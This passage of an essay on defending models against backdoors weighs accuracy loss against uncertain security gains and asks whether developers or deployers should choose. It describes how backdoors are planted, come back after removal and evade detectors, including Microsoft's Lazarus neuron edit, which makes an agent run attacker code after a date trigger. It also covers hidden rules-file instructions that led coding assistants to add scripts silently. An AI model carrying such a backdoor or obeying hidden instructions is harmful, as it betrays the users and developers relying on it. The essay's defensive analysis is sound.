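| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

All five published defences seemed to work, and all five lost most of their effect after retuning. With the blended trigger, one poisoned picture brought the backdoor in the FST model back to 99.9%, while the never-poisoned model reached 8.1%. Giving up more accuracy did not make removal last longer. FST lost 0.6 points of accuracy and BTI-DBF lost 1.9, and both backdoors came back to over 90%.

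The backdoors did not always return so fully. A BadNets backdoor that I-BAU had removed came back to 100% in ResNet-18, but to only 18% in the larger ResNet-50.

For a backdoor to return this way outside a laboratory, poisoned pictures have to get into the data used to fine-tune the cleaned model. That could happen to a developer who collects pictures from the internet, and the attacker would need far fewer poisoned pictures than the 2,500 that planted the backdoor. The experiment does not show that backdoors return after fine-tuning on clean data.

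Min and colleagues also built an attack that adds a faint pattern to pictures already carrying the trigger, without changing the cleaned model's weights. It raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on a model that had never been poisoned. Making the pattern required a retuned copy of the cleaned model. Patterns made against one defence still succeeded 32% of the time on average against models cleaned with the other defences.

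### What lasting removal costs

To find out why exact purification lasts and the other defences don't, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

mixed weights = (1 − t) · backdoored weights + t · cleaned weights

Mixtures of the two models range from the cleaned model alone (t = 1) to the backdoored model alone (t = 0). With the published defences, attack success had risen by more than 20 points by the time the backdoored model made up a little over half of the mixture. With exact purification, attack success stayed low until the backdoored model's share passed 80%.

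Min and colleagues conclude that the published defences stop too early. Training ends when the model no longer responds to the trigger, but its weights are still close to weights that do respond, and a few steps of retuning are enough to restore the backdoor. Their reasoning resembles the case for D3, which also moves a model away from its suspect weights, but they did not test D3.

Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), trains on clean pictures and on pictures with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF. It minimises

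loss = average CE(output of the model with weights W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖, correct label)

The defence takes a step of length ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored weights W₀. Each update to W corrects the mistakes the model makes at that point, which pushes W further from W₀. A longer step makes the removal more durable but lowers accuracy, as the next table shows for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, where the model scored 94.8% before the defence.

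| ρ | Clean accuracy | Attack success before retuning | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. It reduces attack success by less than 5 points when measured before retuning, but by about 30 points when measured after. Raising ρ further to 0.9 lowers accuracy by another 1.3 points and adds very little security. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a floor such as 92%. A defender can check clean accuracy without the trigger, but she can't tell from it that she could have stopped at 0.5.

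PAM's reported accuracy loss is around 2%. That is right for CIFAR-10, but the same paper reports average losses of 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Exact purification lost 2.4 points on Tiny ImageNet, so about half of PAM's loss there seems to come from not knowing the trigger. PAM is still a better trade-off than FST, which lost 7.2 points on the same dataset and let attack success return to 77%.

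These results cover only image classifiers, and Min and colleagues leave language models to later work. The results therefore don't show whether the planted-backdoor methods, which removed backdoors from language models with almost no loss of accuracy, would pass the same test.

### Backdoors that appear only in the student

Retuning brings back a backdoor that was once active. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RobustKD's, presents "distillation-conditional backdoors", which are inactive in the teacher from the start and become active only in its students. The attacker trains the teacher against a simulated student, so that the teacher answers correctly even when the trigger is present, but a student that imitates it on clean pictures gets pictures with the trigger wrong.

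The table gives attack success for one teacher per dataset and three students that learned from its scores.

| Dataset | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 student | ShuffleNet-V2 student | EfficientViT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 2.1% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 53.6% |

Even a defender who somehow had the trigger would be misled here. She would try it on the CIFAR-10 teacher, measure an attack success rate of 1.5%, and conclude that the model was safe to distil. The teachers were less accurate than clean ones (92.5% against 94.1% on CIFAR-10, and 64.3% against 70.1% on ImageNet), but only someone with a clean version of the same model to compare against would notice the difference.

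Chen and colleagues list seven detectors that the teachers evaded. One of them, Neural Cleanse, scores each class and flags any score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Two of the three CIFAR-10 teachers stayed well below 2. The third scored 2.01 and 2.10 on two classes that the attacker had not targeted. Chen and colleagues count these as false alarms, although a cautious repository would still have rejected the model.

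The students' high attack success may not come entirely from the teacher. The attacker first shapes the trigger to mislead an ordinary teacher and its student, and such a pattern could also fool a model with no backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attack success in the students was only 1 to 2% with a plain white patch, and 5 to 84% when they kept the shaped trigger but left out the simulated student. Wang and Zhao avoid this ambiguity by allowing only weak triggers, which have almost no effect on a model without a backdoor. If a shaped trigger also exploits a general weakness, a defence that erases the backdoor would leave that weakness in place.

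Chen and colleagues recommend testing every student for backdoors, even if its teacher and the distillation data have passed all checks. A certificate from the upstream developer or the repository is weak evidence that the student is clean. The downstream developer has to test again, and if she decides on removal, her own model loses accuracy.

### Backdoors that wait for the model to be adapted

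Developers can also adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, they train a border of pixels that goes around every picture and makes the model perform a new task. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, planted backdoors that respond only if a picture has both a trained border and the trigger. The developer trains the border herself, and the attacker never sees it.

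On CIFAR-10, an adapted ResNet-50 gave the attacker's answer for 98.7% of pictures with the trigger, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. Without the border, pictures with the trigger were assigned to the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, the chance rate for 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues also report that clean and poisoned models misclassify exactly the same share of these pictures, which is hard to believe because the poisoned ResNets were about 4 points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

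Yang and colleagues tried three detectors on six poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of them, while MNTD caught both versions of the largest model but mostly missed the other four. They attribute these failures to the backdoor being dormant. But they describe running the detectors on the adapted models, border included, so one of the two conditions was already met. If so, dormancy can't fully explain the failures, and the obvious precaution of testing again after adaptation might not be enough.

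The three removal methods did no better by Yang and colleagues' scoring. NAD lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on the new task from 91.0% to 81.7% and left attack success at 99.1%. D-BR reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.5% to 13.9% without removing the backdoor. A pruning method called CLP suppressed the backdoor but cut accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes the result as too degraded to rely on.

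However, a clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way scored only 54.1%. The poisoned model did better because the attacker had also trained it on examples of the developer's task. After CLP, its accuracy was 25 points lower than before but only 2 points below the clean model's. An attacker can evidently make removal look more damaging by supplying a model that outperforms a clean one, and a developer who compares accuracy only before and after the defence would be tempted to keep the backdoor.

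The attack works best when the attacker knows roughly what the developer will use the model for, and when the developer matches the old classes to the new ones as the supplier recommends. When the attacker prepared with faces and the developer's task was recognising objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the adapted model was only 11.5% accurate, which made it too inaccurate to use. Help Net Security notes that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

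### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors might catch the backdoors described so far, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that no practical detector will catch some others. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors explain this reason in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), and Eggen and colleagues summarise the two main constructions.

The first adds a digital signature check alongside the classifier. Only an input with a valid signature sets off the backdoor, and only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature. A deployer who rents access to the model and can only send it inputs has no feasible way of finding one that sets off the backdoor, but someone who can read the weights will easily find the signature check.

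The second withstands inspection of the weights, but the proof covers only a very simple network, with a single hidden layer of random weights. The inspector has to decide which of two distributions the weights of each hidden neuron came from:

clean: N(0, I)

backdoored: N(0, I + θ · ννᵀ)

N stands for the normal distribution, and I means that the weights vary equally in every direction. In the backdoored network they vary slightly more along one secret direction, ν, and θ sets how much more. ν is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. An inspector who knew ν could measure the spread along it, but without ν she has to search an enormous number of sparse directions, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem for suitable sizes, although this rests on an unproven conjecture about finding hidden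 clusters in graphs.

Nobody uses such a network for serious work. Eggen and colleagues applied the idea to two modern image classifiers, but the proof does not hold for those classifiers. Training gives the weights an unknown distribution, and the secret direction is no longer random. It follows the boundary between two classes, and a capable inspector could estimate it. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still infeasible in practice if the inspector can't train a clean model for comparison.

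Their results also show that removing a backdoor sometimes achieves little. They tested each trigger on the clean model as well as the backdoored one. In one blood-cell test, the trigger fooled the clean model 0% of the time and the backdoored model 89% of the time, so removing the backdoor could stop the attack. In one tissue test, the figures were 96% and 100%, so even a perfect defence that restored the clean model would leave the attack working 96% of the time.

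Eggen and colleagues also describe work by Draguns and others on language-model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, even with full access to the weights. An inspector may be able to tell that something is there, but only the attacker can measure how often the backdoor works.

Scanning can therefore lower p, the probability that the model has a backdoor, for the kinds of backdoor that scanners find, but even a clean scan leaves p unchanged for undetectable ones.

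### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

A defender can remove a backdoor without finding it if the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern, as Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

Suppose, as a toy example, that the correct answer is always three times the input, and the attacker has made the model answer wrongly when the input is 7, which the defender doesn't know. To get the answer for 7, she picks a random number, say 41, and adds it to 7 to get 48. She then asks the model about 48 and 41 and subtracts the second answer from the first, which gives 144 − 123 = 21. The model never receives the 7. If the numbers wrap around at some maximum, as on a clock, each question taken alone is completely random, so the attacker can't make it hit the trigger.

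The accuracy guarantee for this example is easy to work out. If the model is wrong on a share ε of random inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with probability ε, so

chance of a wrong result ≤ 2ε

With ε at 1%, the result is right at least 98% of the time for every input, including the one the attacker chose. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors rarer. The defender needs only the model's answers, so a deployer who rents access could do this too. The security guarantee follows from accuracy on random inputs, which the deployer can measure.

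The guarantee in the 2024 results requires the correct answers to be close to a linear or polynomial function, or to another function with a similarly simple structure. Nobody knows a rule like this for recognising stop signs or for answering questions well. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign produces noise, and there is no way to subtract one label from another. The guarantee is therefore not available for the models that developers download.

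### Comparing a measured loss with an estimated gain

For these models, the developer has to compare an accuracy loss that she can measure with a security gain that she can only estimate. The earlier example of a defence that costs 3 points of accuracy and lowers attack success from 95% to 5% can be extended to include the doubts raised here. The defence is worth using if a successful attack is at least this many times as harmful as an ordinary mistake:

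break-even harm = accuracy cost / (p · s · f · fall in attack success)

Again, p is the probability of a backdoor, s is the probability that removal works on it and lasts, and f is the share of inputs that carry the trigger if there is a backdoor. For simplicity, assume that removal lowers accuracy by the same amount whether or not there is a backdoor.

With f at one in 10,000 and both p and s at 1, the break-even harm is about 333, as before. If removal has only an even chance of lasting, the break-even harm doubles to 667. If the chance that the model has a backdoor is also just 1%, it rises to about 67,000. A developer could defend any of these assumptions, but they lead to opposite decisions about whether to give up 3 points of accuracy.

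She can narrow down s to some extent by testing the defence herself. She could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, run the defence, retune the copy on a few poisoned examples as Min and colleagues did, and see whether the backdoor returns. If it does, she should not give up much accuracy for that defence. If it doesn't, she has learned that the defence holds against her own backdoor, but an attacker's may differ.

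## The case for developers setting the trade-off

Two people can weigh the same accuracy loss against the same uncertain gain and reach opposite decisions, so it matters who decides. One view is that developers should, because they can prevent or remove a backdoor more cheaply than anyone else. This argument draws on accident law, the economics of information security and government guidance for software makers, and extending it to backdoor defences takes further reasoning. Among backdoor researchers, Hong and colleagues come close to this view when they leave the choice to whoever distils the model.

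### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and the expense of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge each accident to the party who could have prevented it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. If a saw maker can fit a guard for £5 but each buyer would have to spend £50 on one, the saw maker should pay for injuries from unguarded saws. It will then fit the guard if doing so saves more than £5 in injury payments.

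An honest upstream developer is in much the same position as the saw maker. She has the weights, the computing power and the original training data. With all of that data, she can use defences such as fine-pruning and lose much less accuracy. She can also screen the data before training, which someone who downloads the finished model usually can't do.

A deployer who rents access to a model has far fewer options. For example, Microsoft's scanner for poisoned language models needs the model's files, according to The Hacker News (2026).

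A developer who cleans a model before release can also protect everyone who builds on it later. If 500 companies fine-tune the model, one round of cleaning replaces 500, and it protects the companies that would never have cleaned the model themselves. However, all 500 also inherit the loss of accuracy, including those that would have preferred to accept the risk of a backdoor.

People tend to keep default settings, which strengthens the case for developers setting the trade-off. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that far more employees of a US company saved for a pension when the company enrolled them automatically, and that many kept the contribution rate it had picked for them. Deployers are probably even more likely to keep a model's default level of defence, because changing it means retraining the model. If developers publish undefended models with instructions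 for cleaning them, most of those models will presumably stay undefended.

In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Developers are clearly best placed to act, but they are less well placed to compare. They can measure the accuracy loss but often don't know how much harm an attack would do in somebody else's product.

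The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. His example was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

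Calabresi's and Anderson's arguments therefore support letting developers choose the trade-off only if they also bear the harm from choosing badly. A developer who decides how much accuracy to lose but pays nothing after an attack is in the same position as the British banks.

### Secure by design

Governments already take a similar view of ordinary software. In October 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) updated *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, its joint guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from countries including Australia, Canada, Germany and the UK. The guidance also applies to companies that make AI models.

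The central idea is that software makers, rather than their customers, should do most of the work of keeping products secure. CISA wants products to be secure out of the box, with features such as multi-factor authentication at no extra charge. Business customers should also hold their suppliers accountable for security, as Inside Privacy's *CISA publishes international guidance on implementing security by design* explains.

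CISA and its partners suggest replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which tell them how to relax safe settings and what the risks are. A developer could apply this to backdoors by publishing the cleaned model as the standard version and offering the more accurate, uncleaned one with a warning.

The secure-by-design guidance applies only partly to backdoor removal. Fixing a bug in code takes programmers' time but leaves the product working as well as before, while removing a backdoor may leave every customer with a less accurate model. Multi-factor authentication is a closer parallel because it adds a little time to each login, but users can see that delay and complain about it. Secure by design is a good argument for making developers responsible for removing backdoors, but it gives them much less help in deciding how much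 accuracy their customers should lose.

CISA's secure-by-design guidance is voluntary. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) describes it as a step towards the Biden administration's aim of making software makers liable for security flaws. More than 200 manufacturers have since signed CISA's pledge to follow the principles.

Three years later, CISA still places the responsibility on software makers. Its August 2026 review urged them to eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of asking customers to install fixes faster. The review found that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities came from types of flaw that have ranked among the most common nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) points out that the agency does not explain why years of voluntary pledges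 have achieved so little.

CISA's October 2026 strategy promises more guidance on software security and supply-chain transparency, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. But the agency has fewer people to do the work. Workforce reductions have affected roughly a third of its staff, according to Nextgov, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026).

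Industry bodies are also promoting the idea. A new European standard on software security is based on an earlier edition of *Secure by Design v1.1 A Guide to Assessing Software Security Practices* (2026), which the Center for Internet Security produced with the industry group SAFECode.

### What an upstream developer can prevent

Even a careful upstream developer may miss poison in her training data. The Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that about 250 tampered documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, and that this number does not rise with the model's size. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* notes that a few hundred files are easy to overlook in a huge and varied training set. Banerjee's post on protecting AI systems from tampering observes that poisoned examples may also leave no obvious trace in the finished weights.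 Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors.

An attacker can also edit the finished model instead of tampering with its training data. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in November 2026 with a technique called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten neurons and needs no retraining.

The Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a simple classifier on about 50 examples to detect the trigger in a request from the model's internal activity. The attacker then reprograms a neuron that ordinary requests rarely activate, so that it recognises the trigger and forces a particular token into the answer. Several such neurons in a chain can produce a whole command. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent worked normally until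 the date reached 2027, when it was to download and run the attacker's code.

The attacker needs write access to the model's checkpoint, the file that stores its weights. A stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide that access, so models a company builds for itself are exposed too. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

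The upstream developer is most clearly the least-cost avoider when the backdoor is of this kind. If she has kept an untouched copy of the weights, she can compare the two files, find the edited neurons and restore the original without losing any accuracy. A downstream developer without the original might try fine-pruning, which removes idle neurons, but she would risk losing accuracy and could not be sure that the backdoor was gone.

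Microsoft is also working on cryptographic signatures for its Foundry platform, which would let customers check that nobody has altered a model. A signature proves where a file came from but not that it is harmless, and an attacker may gain access to the publisher's account. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two versions of Microsoft's official Agent Framework package that stole passwords and access keys while the framework worked as usual. The second version appeared after the package index had quarantined the first, so the attacker still had access, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). This was a software package rather than a model, but customers who download models trust a publisher's name in the same way.

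The argument fails if the upstream developer is the attacker, and planting a backdoor is cheap. Digital Trends describes an experiment by the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, who used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code that lets attackers take over the computer it runs on. It took her about an hour and less than $100. The threat of paying damages might deter a large company from doing this, but not someone who uploads a modified model anonymously.

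### What falls to the downstream developer

When nobody can rely on the upstream developer, the downstream developer is the next party who can change the weights. She chooses the original model, the new training data and the defence. In *Trained to betray*, a report by Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code. She can introduce either one through her choice of training data or original model.

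She has several options that don't reduce accuracy, and it makes sense to try these before a defence that does. She can ask the upstream developer how it controls its data sources and looks for poisoning, as *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (Help Net Security, 2026) advises. If she is distilling, she can use real, clean examples instead of generated ones. In the image tests described earlier, this stopped ordinary backdoors but not support-persistent ones.

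Microsoft's advice on Lazarus adds further measures. The table matches them to the parties that control what each one requires.

| Measure | Party able to take it |
|---|---|
| Compare each checkpoint with its declared base model, before deployment and after every update | Downstream developer, or a deployer who has both sets of weights |
| Test for hidden triggers, and have advanced AI agents inspect the weights | Any developer, or a deployer who has the weights |
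| Scan every uploaded model, and warn that third-party checkpoints can be unsafe | Repository |
| Limit an agent's permissions and network access, isolate the code it writes, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Deployer |

None of these measures changes the weights, so none lowers clean accuracy. A developer can't control the measure in the last row if somebody else runs the agent. It may therefore be easiest for developers to remove a backdoor and for deployers to limit what it can do.

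Comparing checkpoints works because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few weights a lot. But it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, and it doesn't work when the student has a different design from its teacher.

The evidence for inspection by AI agents is also thin. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for the method. He adds that catching the researchers' own edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it.

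If the downstream developer is still in doubt after these checks, she has to consider removing the possible backdoor, and a small company may have too little clean data to do that well. For an image model, it could use unlabelled or generated pictures if they resemble the original data closely enough. It would be simpler for the upstream developer to publish a trusted set of clean examples with the model, or to clean the model herself. Otherwise, the small company's cheapest precaution may be to choose a different model.

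### Developers' reasons to underpay for security

Developers may be best able to remove backdoors and still lack a reason to do so. Customers can compare models by their benchmark scores, but no public score shows them how secure each model is. A developer that accepted a lower benchmark score to remove a backdoor would therefore look worse than its competitors, even though its customers were safer.

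Anderson described the same problem in the market for security products. Buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to make it.

The effect on a developer's decision can be large. In the earlier example, a defence that lowers accuracy by 3 points was worth using if a successful attack did at least 333 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If the developer bears the full cost of lower accuracy, through lost sales, but only a tenth of the harm from attacks, her threshold rises to about 3,333. If an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistake, she will then leave out a defence that would have reduced the total harm to everyone.

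Companies have also shown that they would rather leave such risks with users. In 2025 the firm Pillar Security hid instructions in the configuration files that programmers share for use with AI coding assistants. The assistants followed the instructions and added an outside script to the code without mentioning it. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that Cursor said managing the risk was the users' responsibility, and GitHub said users must review the code they accept. This attack didn't involve an inherited backdoor, and programmers could read the code before using it. But they couldn't see the hidden instructions, so the companies were much better placed to catch them.

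Supporters of developer control can answer that the incentives can change. A company that runs its own fine-tuned model already bears much of the harm from an attack. Large customers can ask a supplier to run the planted-backdoor test from the previous section and share the results, so that they can compare more than accuracy. Liability would directly raise the developer's share of the harm, but it would require legal intervention. These are good answers, but anyone who gives them concedes that developers who choose freely and bear little of the harm will probably choose too little security.

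### One setting for many uses

Upstream developers also can't know every use of their models. The same image classifier might sort holiday photographs or help to steer a vehicle, and an accuracy loss that makes sense for steering may be needless for sorting photographs.

A developer could respond by publishing more than one version. With Min and colleagues' method, for example, she could make a stronger setting the default and offer a weaker one to customers who want the extra accuracy. She could also publish how well each version resists backdoors she planted herself. This would keep most of the benefit of a safe default, but she would have to admit that some customers can judge their own needs better than she can.

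Another objection is that a common defence gives every user the same weakness. In 2003 Dan Geer and colleagues made this argument about Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing, warning that one flaw could affect most of the world's machines at once. An attacker who learns how to get past a popular developer's defence could likewise attack every model built on hers. Variety would help, but perhaps less than one might hope, since the patterns that Min and colleagues used to reactivate backdoors after one defence sometimes also worked after another.

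However, models that descend from one backdoored original already share a weakness before any flawed repair. Correcting a mistake after release may be the worse problem. When the stolen-password code turned up in Microsoft's package, users could go back to the last clean version. An upstream developer can replace her own model just as quickly, but everyone who has already fine-tuned or distilled the old one still has the backdoor, and must either repeat that work or remove the backdoor themselves.

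## The case for users setting the trade-off

An upstream developer can't choose one level of defence that suits both a photo-album app and a delivery robot built on the same image classifier, so another view is that users should choose the level themselves.

In this argument, "user" usually means the deployer. The app company and the robot maker each know how far they trust the source of their model, who might want to attack them and how serious an error would be. End users, such as the app's customers, may also know how an error would affect them, but they rarely know that the trade-off can be adjusted.

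### Guidance that leaves the choice to context

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view of AI risks in general. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept, because the right level is "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". NIST adds that the developer of a pre-trained model may see its risks differently from the organisation that deploys it.

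In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the same framework, NIST says that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and that measuring a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it. That depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", and NIST wants organisations to be open about their choice and able to justify it.

NIST's framework only partly supports leaving the decision to deployers. NIST uses "robustness" to mean performing well in many different circumstances, and it discusses poisoned data separately, under security. It also says that everyone involved shares responsibility for deciding whether and how to use an AI system, and warns that deployers may overlook risks specific to their own use. The framework, which NIST is now revising, better supports the claim that the setting should vary than the claim that deployers alone should choose it.

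### A choice between two kinds of error

Anyone deciding whether to clean a model may leave a backdoor in place, or may give up accuracy to remove one that was never there. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Here, the hypothesis is that the model has no backdoor.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. In the same way, a clean scan might satisfy the app company but not the robot maker, even if they use the same model.

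Rudner treated the decision as a value judgement, but one that scientists have to make themselves. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, wanted to leave it to the people who use the science. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same test results could justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, her verdict can't suit both the physician and the vet. She should instead give them both the probability that it is safe and let each decide.

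Jeffrey also considered applying the strictest standard to everyone, but objected that it would be wrong for anyone with less at stake. The same objection applies when an upstream developer publishes only one version of her model, cleaned heavily enough for the most dangerous use.

### A worked example

A deployer can write the decision as a rule. A defence is worth using if

p · q · a · H > c · L

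This is the break-even formula from the discussion of lasting security, rearranged and with q in place of f. For simplicity, we assume the backdoor does not return after removal. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Who is best placed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a backdoor | 1% | Nobody reliably; the upstream developer knows most about the training |
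| q | Share of inputs with the trigger, if there is a backdoor | 0.1% | The attacker; the deployer knows who can send inputs |
| a | Fall in attack success | 0.9 | Developers and researchers who plant test backdoors |
| H | Harm from one successful attack | – | The deployer |
| c | Expected accuracy loss | 0.14 or 5.7 points | A developer with a never-poisoned twin; the deployer, on its own tasks |
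| L | Cost of one ordinary error | – | The deployer and its end users |

The two values of c are the expected losses for fine-tuning and I-BAU at p = 1%, based on Xu and colleagues' figures. Comparing only the accuracy losses means assuming that both defences are equally effective, which they often aren't.

Suppose the deployer handles a million inputs a year and there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor. If it does, 1,000 of those inputs carry the trigger and the defence stops 900 attacks, so on average it stops nine attacks a year. Fine-tuning causes 1,400 extra mistakes a year, so it is worth using if an attack is more than about 156 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. I-BAU causes 57,000 extra mistakes, which raises the threshold to about 6,300 times.

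If an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistake for a deployer, the deployer should therefore accept the smaller loss in accuracy but not the larger one. If an attack is only 50 times as harmful, as it might be for the photo app, the deployer should accept neither loss.

Nobody knows p well, but some deployers can decide without knowing it. If p is 5%, fine-tuning is worth using once an attack is about 40 times as harmful as a mistake. If p is 0.1%, the threshold is about 1,400 times. For any p in this range, fine-tuning is not worth using below 40 and is worth using above 1,400, so only deployers in between need a better estimate.

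Writing the rule down also makes it easier to criticise. MacGillivray (2019) argues that value judgements belong in a structured analysis of the decision, not mixed informally into risk assessments. If a deployer states H and L as numbers, its customers can challenge them more easily than a claim that the model is secure enough.

### The attacker chooses q

The attacker chooses what share of inputs contain the trigger, so a deployer cannot estimate it from past records as they could a machine's failure rate. The attacker can wait for years before using a backdoor, so a year without an attack is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The attacker can also choose the most damaging moment. H should therefore be the harm from an attack somebody would bother to carry out, which may be much greater than the harm from a randomly timed one.

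One response is to plan for the worst case with the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought it too pessimistic as a general rule for science because it treats nature as a malevolent opponent. A deployer may really have such an opponent, so the rule makes more sense here.

However, it can justify almost any loss of accuracy. If q is 10% instead of 0.1%, fine-tuning is worth using once an attack is only 1.6 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, and I-BAU once an attack is about 63 times as harmful. The deployer could instead estimate how many triggered inputs an attacker could plausibly get into the system before anyone noticed.

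That number depends on the deployment. It is probably lower for a model that only a company's own staff can use than for one that reads public web pages. The deployer can also lower it, without reducing accuracy, by restricting who may send inputs. But some triggers occur without an attacker sending anything. Ordinary long conversations set off the length-based backdoor of Wen and colleagues, so q could be above one half for a deployer whose conversations are usually long.

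### Settings that deployers could change

A deployer can't make much use of this rule if the developer offers only one level of defence. The simplest remedy is for the developer to release several versions of the model with different levels.

Min and colleagues cleaned models with PAM at several settings. If we measure attack success after retuning and keep p and q as before, raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth the lost accuracy if an attack is more than about 2,300 times as harmful as a mistake. Raising it again to 0.9 is worth it only if an attack is more than about 54,000 times as harmful. Deployers could pick a version without retraining anything, but only if the developer published each version's accuracy and attack success.

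A defence can also leave the model unchanged and give each input a suspicion score. The deployer holds back inputs that score above a threshold, and can change the threshold within minutes. A lower threshold catches more triggers but also holds back more harmless inputs. The same rule applies, with c as the share of harmless inputs held back and L as the cost of a delay or a human check. The filter may still miss an unexpected kind of trigger. For defences that change the weights, a deployer could instead tell the developer how much loss it will tolerate. D3, for example, takes such a limit as a setting.

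### A path between two models

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a repair method that produces a range of models. It relies on mode connectivity, the finding that a curved path of accurate networks can often join two trained networks of the same design.

The defender starts with two models that may both have a backdoor. She joins their weights, w₁ and w₂, with the curve

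φ(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₂

At t = 0 the curve gives the first model and at t = 1 the second. θ is a third set of weights, which bends the path. The defender leaves the two ends fixed and trains θ on clean data to minimise

loss = average CE of the model φ(t), with t drawn at random between 0 and 1

Nothing in the loss preserves the backdoor, so models away from the ends of the path tend to lose it. Once θ has been trained, anyone who has it and the weights of the two end models can choose a value of t and calculate a new model without further training.

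Zhao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Before the repair, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. The two backdoored models scored 85% and 87% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and about 95% and 92% on SVHN. The table shows the point the researchers chose on each path, t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 for SVHN.

| Dataset and clean pictures | Path: clean accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
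|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
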